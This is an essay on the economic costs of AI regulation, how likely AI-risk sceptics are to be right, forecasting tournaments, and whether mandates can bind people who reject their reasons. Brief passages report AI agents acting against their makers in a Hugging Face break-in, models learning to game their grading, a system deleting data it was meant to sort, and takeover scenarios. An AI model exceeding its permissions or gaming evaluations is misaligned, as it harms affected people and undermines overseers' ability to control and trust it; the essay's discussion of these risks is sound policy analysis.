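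The apps that developers never launched matter more than the ones they withdrew, which had usually already failed to attract many users. A developer deciding whether to launch an app has to guess its revenue, and goes ahead if the guess exceeds the cost. The GDPR raised costs and made advertising less profitable, so developers dropped the apps that they expected to be only marginally profitable. If their guesses were accurate, users would lose only apps that few people wanted. But if success were random, halving the number of launches would also halve the number of successful apps.

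The data looked more like the lottery, because the number of new apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations within a year of launch fell almost as much as the number of launches. Janßen and colleagues used these results in a market model that allowed for users switching to similar apps, and estimated that consumer surplus would be 32% lower in the long run.

The estimate of departures has a serious problem. Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) concluded that it mostly measured Google's removal of old and low-quality apps, which was happening at the same time. In December 2017, Google had announced that apps would have to meet a minimum technical standard. The number of apps then dropped by more than 116,000 on one day in late March 2018, nearly two months before the GDPR took effect. Apple's store, which had always removed outdated apps, saw no similar fall.

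The estimate of new apps is more reliable, because launches also fell by about half on Apple's store, which Google's clear-out can't explain. Something else that affected both stores might explain the drop, and the GDPR applied to so many developers worldwide that there was no good comparison group. In a survey of 650 German developers, one in eleven said they had held back a finished app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in seven had withdrawn one. So the law probably did stop some apps, but the 32% figure depends on attributing nearly the whole decline to the law.

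How much of this applies to frontier AI depends on who the rule affects. The GDPR reached hundreds of thousands of small developers, for whom a few weeks of legal work could cost more than an app earned. A law that binds only frontier developers affects a handful of companies, for whom paperwork costs very little compared with training. The lottery better describes the startups that build products on top of frontier models, because nobody knows which will succeed. A frontier law could prevent some of those products indirectly, by making the underlying models more expensive or less available.

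### Four working days without ChatGPT

At the start of April 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and it lifted the block in late April after OpenAI responded to them. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) uses the block as a natural experiment. It compares programmers in Italy with programmers in Austria, France and Spain by their daily activity on GitHub, a site where people store and share code. The study covers more than 36,000 users, for four working days before the block began and four after.

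Across all users, the ban had no significant effect on the amount or quality of output, but it reduced the chance that a programmer would close an issue (a reported bug or task) on a given day by 0.45 percentage points, from an average of 1.4%. Less experienced programmers (those with accounts from 2017 or later) did better without ChatGPT. They were about 10% more likely to produce something on the first two working days after the ban, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. The effect then shrank.

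Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT was giving beginners faulty code without their recognizing the faults, but they can't rule out that it was simply a distraction. They conclude by warning that even well-meant bans can cause disruption and costs for society, which fits their result on closing issues but is hard to reconcile with the rest. The study replaces an April 2023 paper that had "unintended consequences" in its title, so anyone who cites the ban as proof of economic damage should check which version they are using.

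The experiment was also mild. Programmers could still use GitHub Copilot, which is made for code, as well as Claude and Google's Bard, and searches for tools to get around the block jumped within days. Removing one of several products for a few days did little harm on average. Removing all of them might have done much more, and a similar ban today would, because AI now writes most of the code at major AI companies, according to Amodei.

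### The chips Nvidia could not sell

Nvidia designed the H20, a less powerful chip than its best ones, to comply with the Biden administration's rules on exports to China. On 9 April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that it would need a license to export the H20 too. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion for unsold stock and purchase commitments (Nvidia 2025). It had sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter before the change, could not ship another $2.5 billion, and expected to lose about $8 billion in sales the following quarter.

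Adding these numbers together would count some of the loss twice, because the $2.5 billion and $8 billion are revenue, and Nvidia would have used part of that revenue to pay for the chips and components it wrote off. The $4.5 billion is closer to the value destroyed. Fortune (2025) reported that Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, told investors the inventory could not be sold or repurposed. According to AllMind's transcript, *NVDA Q1 2026 Earnings Call*, Nvidia had no other market for the chip, and the government gave it no grace period to sell its existing inventory. Nvidia later recovered very little through licenses, with only about $50 million in H20 sales by late 2025, according to the Game Industry Library (2025).

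Much of the lost revenue moved to competitors. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Expects Zero Revenue From China* (2026) reports that Huang said in May 2026 that Nvidia had largely conceded China to Huawei and other local firms, which were doing well. A sale that moves from Nvidia to Huawei is mostly a transfer within the world economy, but it is a loss for the United States. It may be even worse for supporters of export controls, who wanted to hold Chinese AI back. Whether a mandate destroys value therefore depends partly on whose value policymakers count.

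Nvidia itself recovered easily. Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026) reports revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter to October 2026, up from $44.1 billion in the quarter of the write-down. Nvidia's forecast assumes no data center computing revenue from China.

The case shows how expensive it is to change a rule suddenly after a company has built a product to satisfy the old one. Export controls are not safety rules for developers, so we can't use the case to estimate what mandatory testing would cost. But a developer could have the same problem if the government tightened its standards after it had paid to train a model. The loss would often be smaller, because a developer can retrain part of a model or add safeguards, whereas Nvidia could not turn an H20 into a different chip.

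### Misfires

A rule may be worth all of these costs if it works, but they are wasted if it misfires. In a note to *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei explains how Anthropic's own safety rules have misfired. If the company gives itself a rigid list of safety requirements for future models, he writes, requirements that hardly matter will very likely take up 95% of its compliance effort, while some of the biggest risks turn out not to be on the list. The 95% is not a measurement, but Amodei has little reason to exaggerate how badly his own company's safety rules have worked.

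A useless rule wastes money, and it may also make a model more dangerous if the company moves its safety researchers onto the paperwork instead of hiring more lawyers. Few people know how to test a frontier model for dangerous abilities, and while they are busy with a requirement, they can't look for problems elsewhere.

Amodei gives two explanations for why rules miss their target. One comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that the knowledge needed for economic decisions is scattered among too many people for a central authority to gather. Applied to AI, this means that officials don't know which tests reveal real dangers or what each test costs, while the people who train the models know more about both. This is a good argument against detailed rules, but it doesn't show that companies will get things right by themselves. In Hayek's account, prices carry scattered knowledge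 to the people who need it. Nobody pays a price for exposing strangers to the risk of an AI accident, so market prices don't reflect how much that risk matters. Anthropic's list also went wrong even though its writers had all the inside knowledge.

The Collingridge dilemma, named after the British academic David Collingridge, is that a technology is easy to steer while it is new and its effects are unknown, but expensive to change once those effects are clear, because people have come to depend on it. An early rule is therefore likely to target the wrong things, and a late one is likely to be costly even if it is well targeted. Italy's 2023 ban on ChatGPT made little difference to programmers' output, but three years later companies had built their daily work around tools like it, which suggests how fast the cost of a late rule can grow.

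The dilemma, often cited as a reason to wait, is equally a reason not to wait too long. In 2025, Amodei responded to it by supporting transparency laws, which would produce evidence about the risks while there was still time to use it. This approach is sensible if the reports contain information that regulators can act on and if legislators do act on it. Otherwise, the laws only add another requirement that takes effort to meet.

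Other misfires come from careless definitions. Rinehart (2025), in *The Hidden Price Tag of California’s AI Oversight Bill*, describes a bill on automated decisions, AB 1018, so broad that the state's water board warned it might cover Excel workbooks. Frazier (2026), in *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults*, criticizes proposals in Utah and Washington that would make AI companions remind users at set intervals, sometimes every hour, that they are using an AI. Frazier suspects that people will learn to ignore the reminders, and might then ignore a warning that matters. In Europe, the industry group EAIF (2025) wants the EU to cut provisions that add burden without improving safety, and complains that companies can't tell what Article 4 of the AI Act requires of them. Trade groups have an interest in calling rules useless, but a company can't comply efficiently with a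 rule it doesn't understand.

### Who pays

Compliance costs are largely fixed, so they take up a larger share of a small company's revenue. The $840,000 from the RAISE Act example would be about 0.2% of revenue for a company with $500 million and about 17% for one with $5 million. Legislators know this and have set thresholds in the frontier laws to exempt small companies, though few startups could afford to train a frontier model anyway.

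Frazier, who runs a program on AI and law at the University of Texas, reports, without giving figures, that startups say the revenue thresholds don't spare them. They could be right for several reasons. A startup has to read a law to find out that it is exempt, and one small legal technology company told KIBV that the European rules ran to about a thousand pages, more than it could study properly. Large developers may pass their costs on to startups that use their models, or require them by contract to follow the same rules. A startup that hopes to grow also has to plan for crossing the threshold. But all of this would probably cost startups less than direct regulation, and some of the complaints probably concern other AI laws that have no such exemption.

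The burden a mandate places on startups also depends on where it sets the size threshold. Under the original AI Act, only the very smallest firms could use a simplified version of the quality management rules. The law firm Taylor Wessing explains that a slightly larger startup would have faced a significant burden from its first day of business. The 2026 amendments extended the simplified version to small and medium-sized companies.

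A more cynical theory is that large companies want regulation because it hampers their rivals. When Amodei called for mandatory testing in June 2026, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance. The American Conservative made a similar charge. The mechanism is real, and economists call it raising rivals' costs. A company can gain from a rule that costs it $1 million if the same rule keeps out a competitor that would have taken $10 million of its profits. The competitor's would-be customers also lose, because they pay higher prices or do without a better product.

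Revenue thresholds weaken the charge that large AI companies support regulation to hurt smaller competitors, since they exempt the smaller companies and put the cost on the large ones. Rivals above the threshold that have spent less on safety have more to fear, because a law that requires what Anthropic already does would cost Anthropic little and them a lot. A company might want such a law to hurt its competitors, or because it sincerely believed they were endangering people, so we can't infer Anthropic's motive from its support. It is more useful to check whether the law requires a result that any company can achieve, such as keeping a model from helping with biological weapons, or a particular method that the incumbent already uses.

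### Value that a mandate preserves

All the figures so far are gross costs. They leave out whatever the rules achieved, sometimes deliberately. Janßen and colleagues state that their 32% excludes the benefits of privacy, which policymakers would have to weigh against it. Apps did become less intrusive after the GDPR, though they were already moving in that direction. Italy's ban also led OpenAI to address the regulator's concerns before ChatGPT came back.

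A safety mandate can save economic value by preventing accidents. Amodei warns that models like Claude Mythos Preview could disrupt the financial system and critical infrastructure. If a mandated test catches a model that would have done so, the damage prevented should be weighed against the value the mandate destroys. Most of that damage would have fallen on people outside the company. An accident can also destroy value at companies that had nothing to do with it. After the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, Italy closed its nuclear power stations, none of which used the Soviet reactor's design. A frontier developer with a good safety record could likewise lose its business because of a careless rival, so it has a commercial reason to want the rival regulated.

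A mandate can also create economic value by increasing trust. A hospital or bank considering an AI model can't easily check whether the model is safe. If careful and careless developers make the same promises, the buyer may discount the promises of both or buy from neither. Requiring every model to pass a test could make such buyers more willing to buy. Voluntary certification can provide some of this assurance, so only the additional trust a mandate creates counts in its favor. If the test misses the real dangers, that trust is misplaced and makes an accident more likely.

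A mandate can reduce compliance costs when it replaces several others. A single federal reporting rule could spare developers from tracking separate deadlines in California and New York.

Nobody has measured the benefits of mandates on frontier AI, and they are harder to measure than the costs because an accident that a rule prevents leaves no record. This gap in the evidence matters less when a rule costs little. If a transparency law costs each developer about a million dollars a year, preventing even one modest accident would pay for it. An industry-wide delay that costs billions would have to prevent, or have a real chance of preventing, something much worse.

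## Who the sceptics are and how likely they are to be right

The case for an industry-wide delay usually depends on five claims: that AI will become powerful enough to do great harm, that it would then escape control or people would badly misuse it, that this could happen soon, that the delay would help, and that the danger is worse than falling behind China. Someone who rejects any one of these claims has a reason to oppose the delay.

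### Five doubts

Some people doubt that AI will ever be powerful enough. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the term has never referred to a coherent set of technologies and that it lumps together chess programs, translation software and chatbots as part of a marketing pitch. The writer Cory Doctorow calls AI a "word guessing program", according to Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI*. If they are right, the ban proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would have nothing to apply to, since WLRN reports that it covers systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance. But a duty to report security incidents would still make sense, because people can do harm with less capable systems.

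Later evidence has weakened this doubt. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), experts gave a 60% chance that AI would help solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a short list of famous mathematical problems, by 2040. A year later, Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, which is on the list. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*, reports that Anthropic has since used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines of computer-checked code to 76,000. Bender's complaint about vagueness still holds, though, because a law can't regulate "AI" without defining it.

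President Trump accepts that AI will be powerful but doubts that it would take over. On 21 September he wrote that it would be bigger than the Industrial Revolution and suggested renaming it "super intelligence", according to Townhall's *President Trump Says AI Will Be Bigger Than the Internet* (2026). The psychologist Steven Pinker has long argued that a takeover is doubtful because being intelligent doesn't make something want to dominate. The usual reply is that an AI with almost any goal would find money, computers and freedom from interference useful, so it could seek power without wanting it for its own sake. In October, Shapira took up this dispute with Pinker in *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright*.

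Doubts about loss of control weaken the case for rules like the proposed AI Kill Switch Act, which would make developers keep a way to shut down their advanced systems, but not the case for rules on misuse, because a criminal can use an obedient model. July's break-in at Hugging Face makes it hard to deny that AI agents sometimes do things their makers don't want, but it doesn't establish whether such agents could keep going once people tried to stop them.

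Ege Erdil, who worked on AI forecasts before founding the startup Mechanize, mainly doubts that the danger is near. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) gives his median date for full automation as 2040. If he is right, a delay imposed now may provide time that nobody needs yet. A law that lets officials step in only after a model shows a specified dangerous ability would then be much less of a burden, since they might not use the power for years.

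Others doubt that the rule would help. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor wrote in 2024 that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of human extinction. In their essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published by AI as Normal Technology, they favor policies that would do some good even if the risk is negligible. Someone who doubts one rule for this kind of reason may still want a different one.

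The remaining doubt concerns China. In the post of 21 September, Trump wrote "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" and promised not to "stifle Growth". This counts against mandates that slow only American developers. It has little force against a reporting duty that slows nobody, and none against export controls, which are meant to slow China. It also doesn't count against a treaty that binds both countries, though The New Republic's *Trump Tries to Push AI Conspiracy in Order to Protect His Agenda* notes that Beijing dismissed Silicon Valley's warnings in September. The doubt about China also depends on the doubt about control, because a country would gain little by being the first to build the most advanced systems if nobody could control them.

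These differences affect how likely the sceptics are to be right. Suppose a supporter of a mandatory wait thinks there is a 90% chance that AI becomes powerful enough to cause a catastrophe. If it does, she gives a 30% chance that it would escape control, a 50% chance that this would happen while the law is in force, and a 40% chance that the wait would then prevent the disaster. Multiplying these gives about a 5% chance that the wait prevents a catastrophe. She takes AI risk very seriously, but by her own estimates someone who predicts that the wait won't prevent a catastrophe has about a 95% chance of being right. She may still want the wait, because a 5% chance of preventing a catastrophe can be worth a lot.

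### The tournament of 2022 and what came after

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Rose Hadshar, in a post written with the institute, counts 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, who are generalists with a strong record of predicting world events. Participants made forecasts and tried to persuade one another. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster at 0.38%. Few participants changed their minds, even though the institute paid people for being persuasive.

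The experts also disagreed among themselves. A quarter of them gave a probability of 12% or more and a quarter gave 0.25% or less, so some of the experts were sceptics too.

A follow-up study brought together a concerned group, whose median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, and a sceptical group, whose median was 0.12%. The two groups looked for questions that events would settle by 2030 and that might bring them closer, but one of the best they found would close the gap by only about one percentage point on average. Their estimates were much closer for a wider range of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including a major fall in population, with the sceptics at 30% and the concerned group at 40%. Many of the sceptics seem to have doubted that disaster was near, or that it would be total, more than they doubted that AI could go badly wrong.

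By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, both groups had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome that superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts an 8.6% chance. Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

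The results don't show that the experts are also right about extinction. Across all the settled questions, which included climate technology and weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate, and accuracy had no correlation with beliefs about long-term risk. People who expected faster AI progress did better on how powerful AI will be and how soon it will arrive. The tournament has not yet tested anyone on whether powerful AI would escape control.

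The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In May and June 2026 it asked about a catastrophe in which AI kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) shows that the experts' median answers depended heavily on how fast AI advances by 2030. In September the institute put a similar question to four leading AI models and published their answers in *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

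| Median chance of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Experts, if AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, overall | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Experts, if AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| AI models | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

"Slow" means AI is only a capable assistant in 2030, and "rapid" means it matches or beats the best humans at both mental and physical work. The gap between the two rows is useful because everyone can watch which scenario we are heading towards. A sceptic who gives 2% because they expect slow progress has reason to revise that number each time AI beats their expectations. The models' answers deserve some caution, since OpenAI and Anthropic made all four models.

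In 2022 the tournament's experts put the chance of a similar catastrophe by 2100 at 12%, compared with the 2026 panel's 5%. These were different people answering differently worded questions, so the lower figure doesn't show that experts have become less worried. When the institute asked the same experts twice, they had come to expect more of AI. The share who thought its most likely impact by 2040 was that of a "technology of the century", like electricity, rose from 38% to 53% in nine months, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

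The superforecasters are sceptical about extinction, but they thought smaller disasters more likely than the experts or the public did. They gave a 70% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage, compared with 62% from experts and 35% from the public. Someone who thinks extinction very unlikely and opposes a ban on development can therefore still have good reason to support safety rules for AI that runs power grids.

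Estimates also depend heavily on how a survey defines catastrophe. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes an MIT study in which 272 experts judged 18 of 24 AI risks more than 10% likely to cause catastrophic harm by 2030. Those figures are far higher than the panel's 0.3%, but the MIT study counted a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or severe damage to democracy or privacy as catastrophic, while the panel counted only events that killed over 800 million people.

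### Are the estimates worth anything?

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should ignore estimates of extinction risk from AI, whether high or low. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic with past cases, a theory or a record of good forecasts, and that none of these can justify an estimate of this risk.

An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, who form a reference class. Human extinction by AI has no reference class, because nothing like it has happened. Asteroids have never caused human extinction either, but astronomers can use physics and records of thousands of small impacts to estimate how often larger ones should occur. No comparable theory exists for how AI and the institutions around it will develop.

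A forecaster's good record doesn't help much with rare events, as AI as Normal Technology shows with a thought experiment. One forecaster always gives an event's true probability. Another does the same but never goes below 1%, so she says 1% even when the truth is one in a million. Suppose the events they forecast have true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. The two forecasters then differ on only one event in a hundred, and on those events their expected scores are nearly the same. With a floor of ε = 1%, the average gap under the logarithmic score, a common scoring rule, is around ε², or one in ten thousand. Luck makes the scores vary far more than that. The number of forecasts needed to show which forecaster is better grows with 1/ε⁴, and here it is on the order of a hundred million.

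A forecaster could exaggerate tail risks by a factor of ten thousand and still have an excellent record. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that many do exaggerate. People who expect AI to change the world are more likely to become AI researchers. The logarithmic score also gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns 0% to an event that then happens, which encourages forecasters to err on the high side.

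The point about track records seems right to me as far as it goes — but it cuts against low estimates too.

 

Forecasters who put the risk of extinction at one in a million have no better record of predicting extinction than those who put it at 10%. The claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk is also a forecast about extinction, and no reference class, theory or track record supports it. Both groups in the tournament underestimated AI progress on the questions that have been settled, which doesn't suggest that forecasts about AI are always too alarmist.

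Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, replies that people can estimate the risk by breaking it into steps. Human extinction has no precedent, but each step towards it has partial ones. We can estimate the chance that AI surpasses humans by looking at the fields where it already has. We can estimate the chance that it pursues the wrong goals by looking at existing failures, such as a system that was supposed to sort data quickly and deleted it instead. For the chance that this ends in human extinction, Tokson points to the species that humans and invasive animals have wiped out. Multiplying the three probabilities gives an estimate of the risk.

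The method shows where people disagree, but it doesn't make the answer precise. If the probability of each of the three steps could reasonably be from 10% to 50%, their product could be from 0.1% to 12.5%, a range about as wide as the disagreement in the tournament. The quality of the evidence also differs between steps. Evidence on the first has improved greatly since 2024, and the Hugging Face incident is better evidence on the second than anything Tokson had. The third still depends on an analogy with animals displaced by a species they did not design and could not switch off.

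Forecasters make a more modest defense of numerical estimates. They argue that calling a risk "negligible" is also an estimate, but one that is vaguer and harder to check against later events. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose research made superforecasters famous, is involved in the institute's project with AI models, which also covers smaller losses of money and life. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, points out that we can observe these losses and that they may tell us something about the larger risks. Harford also quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who called a 10% chance of doom "not unreasonable" and added that nobody really knows how to make a sensible estimate.

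The two sides disagree less than they appear to. Narayanan and Kapoor republished their essay in AI as Normal Technology in October as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, with a preface that calls today's estimates "no more rigorous" than those of 2024. But Narayanan advises the institute's expert panel and considers it extremely valuable, because he objects to forecasts of extinction, not to forecasting in general. A legislator could reasonably do the same and give more weight to forecasts of cyberattacks or AI abilities than to any estimate of extinction risk.

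### Where people stood in late 2026

By November few prominent sceptics were saying that AI would stay weak. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call it transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. They think people and organizations will adapt slowly, which limits how fast AI can change society. They also see a "growing chasm" between tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as formal proofs, and open-ended tasks. When they had AI agents carry out open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. Because they expect highly capable models to remain widely available, they want society to become better at withstanding misuse and accidents, rather than rely only on controlling the models.

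The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel moved much further. In a 2025 interview on the Limitless Podcast, he gave a 60% chance of artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do whatever a human mind can, by 2040. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he expects superintelligence by 2030. He still thinks today's models learn too poorly to replace most office workers, but he now expects that AI will soon do the research that produces better AI. His disagreement with Kapoor and colleagues is therefore largely about whether AI research is more like proving theorems, at which AI excels, or more like the open-ended work that the reviewers rejected.

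Hot Air's *How Soon Will AI Dramatically Change the Economy?* (2026) reports that Patel also thinks a takeover is "very plausible". He mentioned an Anthropic employee who expected AI to beat humans at AI research within nine months, and who said he had inside information he couldn't discuss. That may be true, but sceptics can't be expected to change their minds based on evidence they aren't allowed to see.

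Erdil is sceptical about a 2027 emergency, but he still gives about a 20% chance that self-improving AI will produce systems more competent than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo, who debated him in November, puts it above 50%. They agreed that the difference was not huge and that society needs a serious plan in either case. They also agreed that the United States should stop antagonizing China if it may one day need a treaty.

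At the other end, Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback, told an audience in Toronto in November that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", Forbes Australia reports. He worries that training rewards models for high scores, not for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading.

In posts in September, Trump called the takeover claim a "HOAX", arguing that no industry's leaders had ever called for regulation that would ruin them and that the same people had wrongly predicted that global warming would kill everyone within twelve years. Failed predictions of doom are a fair reason to ask for evidence before accepting a new one. But they can't show that the new one is false, because nobody would survive to discuss a prediction of human extinction that came true. Most Americans seem unconvinced by Trump.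 In a Politico poll cited by Townhall, 63% said AI poses at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity.

### Disagreement and confidence

The philosopher David Christensen imagines two friends who each work out their share of a restaurant bill. One gets $43 and the other $45. If they are equally good at arithmetic, neither has much reason to trust their own answer over their friend's, and both should become less confident. Some philosophers reply that the friend who did the sum correctly may stick to their answer. This is little help to legislators weighing AI risk, who can't tell which side has reasoned correctly.

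Doubting one's own estimate raises a low estimate proportionally far more than it lowers a high one. Take a sceptic at 0.12% and a worrier at 20%, the medians in the follow-up study. If the sceptic allows a one-in-ten chance that the worrier's estimate is right, his own rises to about 2%, some 17 times higher. If the worrier makes the same allowance for the sceptic, hers falls only to 18%. A sceptic therefore needs great confidence in his own reasoning to keep his estimate near zero when informed people put it at 20%.

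The same arithmetic would let anyone raise everybody's estimate by announcing a frightening number, so it matters whether the other person has good grounds for the one-in-ten. The experts and the superforecasters have similar records, so neither group has good reason to dismiss the other. A hundred researchers who formed their views from the same few essays provide much less evidence than a hundred who reached them separately. Averaging did help in the tournament, where the median forecast was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's, but this has been shown only for questions that events had settled.

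Allowing for disagreement therefore supports putting the chance of catastrophe well above zero and well below 50%, but not at any particular number in that range. It also supports Amodei's premise that the doubters may be right. That support is strongest for doubts about whether a particular rule would work and weakest for doubts about whether AI will be powerful.

### Sceptics with money at stake

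The New Republic reports that Trump's 2026 financial disclosures show he spent millions of dollars on stock in companies such as Nvidia, Microsoft and Alphabet. This doesn't make him wrong, any more than Amodei's stake in Anthropic makes Amodei wrong.

How much we learn from someone's opinion does depend on their interests. If an investor would deny the risk whether or not it was real, we learn nothing from the denial. We learn more when people speak against their own interests. Erdil's company works on automating jobs, so he would seem to gain if customers thought full automation was close, yet he puts it at 2040. People who warn about AI can have interests too, since talk of world-changing power may help sell a company's shares.

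We can judge someone's argument without considering their financial interest. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, opposed AI regulation, which could have cost his firm money. *I Called Out a16z Partner (Martin Casado) for Downplaying AI Capabilities*, an account by his critic Shapira, describes his view in 2024 that AI is a matter of statistical models and simulation, and that "the only way to simulate the universe is to be the universe". This argument is weak whatever his interest, because human engineers can't simulate the universe either, and an AI would only have to be better at engineering than they are.

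Self-interest does the most damage where outsiders can't check the evidence. Frontier developers test their own unreleased models and decide which results to publish. A company that wants to avoid regulation can leave out alarming results, and one that wants to impress investors can leave out disappointing ones. Everyone else then argues about risk from a selected sample, which can mislead both honest sceptics and honest worriers.

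## Binding people who reject the reasons

A mandate can bind sceptics who have weighed the evidence honestly and still think the rule is pointless. Premise 3 of Amodei's argument treats this as a drawback. It could be a moral drawback, if the state wrongs people by forcing them to act on a belief they reasonably reject, whether or not they resist. It could also be a practical one, if those people fight back and make later laws harder to pass.

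### The principle behind the moral claim

Narayanan and Kapoor make the moral claim in their essay on extinction forecasts for AI as Normal Technology. They say a core principle of liberal democracy is that the state should not limit people's freedom because of "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject". They argue that officials who act on a forecast must be able to explain the forecast to the public, especially if the policy imposes large and uneven burdens. Their example is a restriction on open models, which anyone can download and modify. People and companies that benefit from these models would have to give them up because of a risk that is still speculative. Narayanan and Kapoor don't mind companies using the same forecasts for their own decisions, so they separate voluntary measures from mandates much as Amodei does.

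The principle goes back to the American philosopher John Rawls. *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited* (Rawls, 1997) starts from the observation that people in a free society will always hold religious, philosophical and moral views that they can't reconcile. They still live under one set of laws, in a society they are born into and leave only when they die. Rawls argues that officials using political power must therefore sincerely believe that their reasons are sufficient, and must reasonably think that other citizens might reasonably accept those reasons too. This duty applies to judges, officials and candidates for office, but not to private associations. Anthropic may therefore delay its own model for reasons that hardly anyone shares, but a senator who wants to delay every company's models needs reasons that other citizens could reasonably accept.

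Narayanan and Kapoor's version is stricter than Rawls's. Rawls asks for reasons that others might reasonably accept, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor exclude beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Many beliefs can be reasonably accepted or rejected. For example, the experts' median estimate in the 2022 tournament was a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. One reasonable person could accept that estimate and another could reject it, so a law based on it might meet Rawls's standard and still violate Narayanan and Kapoor's.

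The philosopher Gerald Gaus came closer to the strict version in *Coercion, Ownership, and the Redistributive State* (2010), which argues that respect for people as free and equal requires the state to justify coercive laws to all members of the public. Barrett and Schmidt call this the public justification principle and apply it to all reasonable people. In Gaus's theory, each person compares a proposed law with having no law, and the proposal is unjustified if anyone who has reasoned well prefers no law. Someone who puts a risk at zero will prefer no law to any rule that costs even a dollar, so a single reasonable sceptic could block every AI safety law.

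### Does the principle rule out too much?

Gaus gave "no law" this advantage because he believed in a presumption of liberty, under which people may do as they like by default and whoever interferes has to justify it. He relied on an example from the philosopher Stanley Benn. A man splitting pebbles on a beach doesn't have to justify himself to a passer-by who asks him to, but she would have to justify handcuffing him.

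Brennan and Freiman (2024), in *How not to argue for the presumption of liberty*, reply that the example proves very little. The man's freedom is the only thing that matters on that beach, so the presumption favors freedom. If only some other concern mattered, the presumption would favor that concern instead. If the man were juggling flasks of an unknown virus, most people would expect him to explain himself. Gaus and the philosopher Shaun Nichols also ran experiments to show that people widely share the intuition about the pebbles, but Brennan and Freiman don't think the results support this.

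Sceptics and worriers disagree about whether an AI developer is more like the man with the pebbles or the man with the flasks, so the presumption can't settle their dispute. Amodei doesn't need the presumption, only the weaker claim that forcing people to act against their judgement counts against a policy, though a large enough benefit can outweigh it.

Tokson objects more broadly that Narayanan and Kapoor's principle, taken seriously, would invalidate a huge share of existing law and prevent most new regulation. Governments have acted on climate change, pandemics and genetic modification when they could only estimate the risks. People also have to follow many tax and banking rules based on theories that some reasonable economists reject.

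Rawls largely avoids this objection because he applied his requirement only to constitutional essentials and matters of basic justice, such as religious liberty and the right to vote. Most banking rules fall outside it, but so does most AI law, such as a duty to report a safety incident within 15 days. A ban on publishing a model comes closer, because it may restrict free speech. Defenders of the principle can keep it this narrow, which leaves existing law alone but gives AI companies little protection. Broadening it enough to protect those companies from safety laws would also threaten the banking rules.

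They could instead separate disputes about values from disputes about facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *Public Reason* explains that the disagreement public reason responds to comes from the normal working of human reason, not from prejudice or self-interest. Religion is the standard case, because no experiment will show which church is right. But a driver who believes he drives safely when drunk is wrong about a fact, and nobody thinks the state needs his agreement before it stops him. A sceptic who thinks AI will never escape human control also disagrees about a fact.

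Values can still affect a factual dispute through the calculations used in it. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) criticizes a calculation by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which assumes a 1% chance that 10^54 people will live in the future. On that assumption, reducing the risk of extinction by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is worth a hundred billion times as much as saving a billion lives. Anyone who accepted this would support almost any mandate that had even a tiny chance of reducing the risk.

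The calculation depends on the view that it is good to bring as many happy people into existence as possible, which many reasonable people reject. Rawls excluded secular moral doctrines of this kind as well as religious ones. A legislator who followed him couldn't base a law on Bostrom's numbers, but she could base the same law on the common defense or the general welfare, both of which Rawls counted as political values. An epidemic made with AI would kill people who are alive now, which is reason enough to object to it without a theory about future generations.

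### Facts that experts dispute

Separating facts from values doesn't fully answer Narayanan and Kapoor, because experts dispute the facts too. Rawls held that officials may rely on science only when it is "not controversial" (quoted in *Rescuing Public Reason Liberalism’s Accessibility Requirement*), and forecasts of an AI takeover are controversial.

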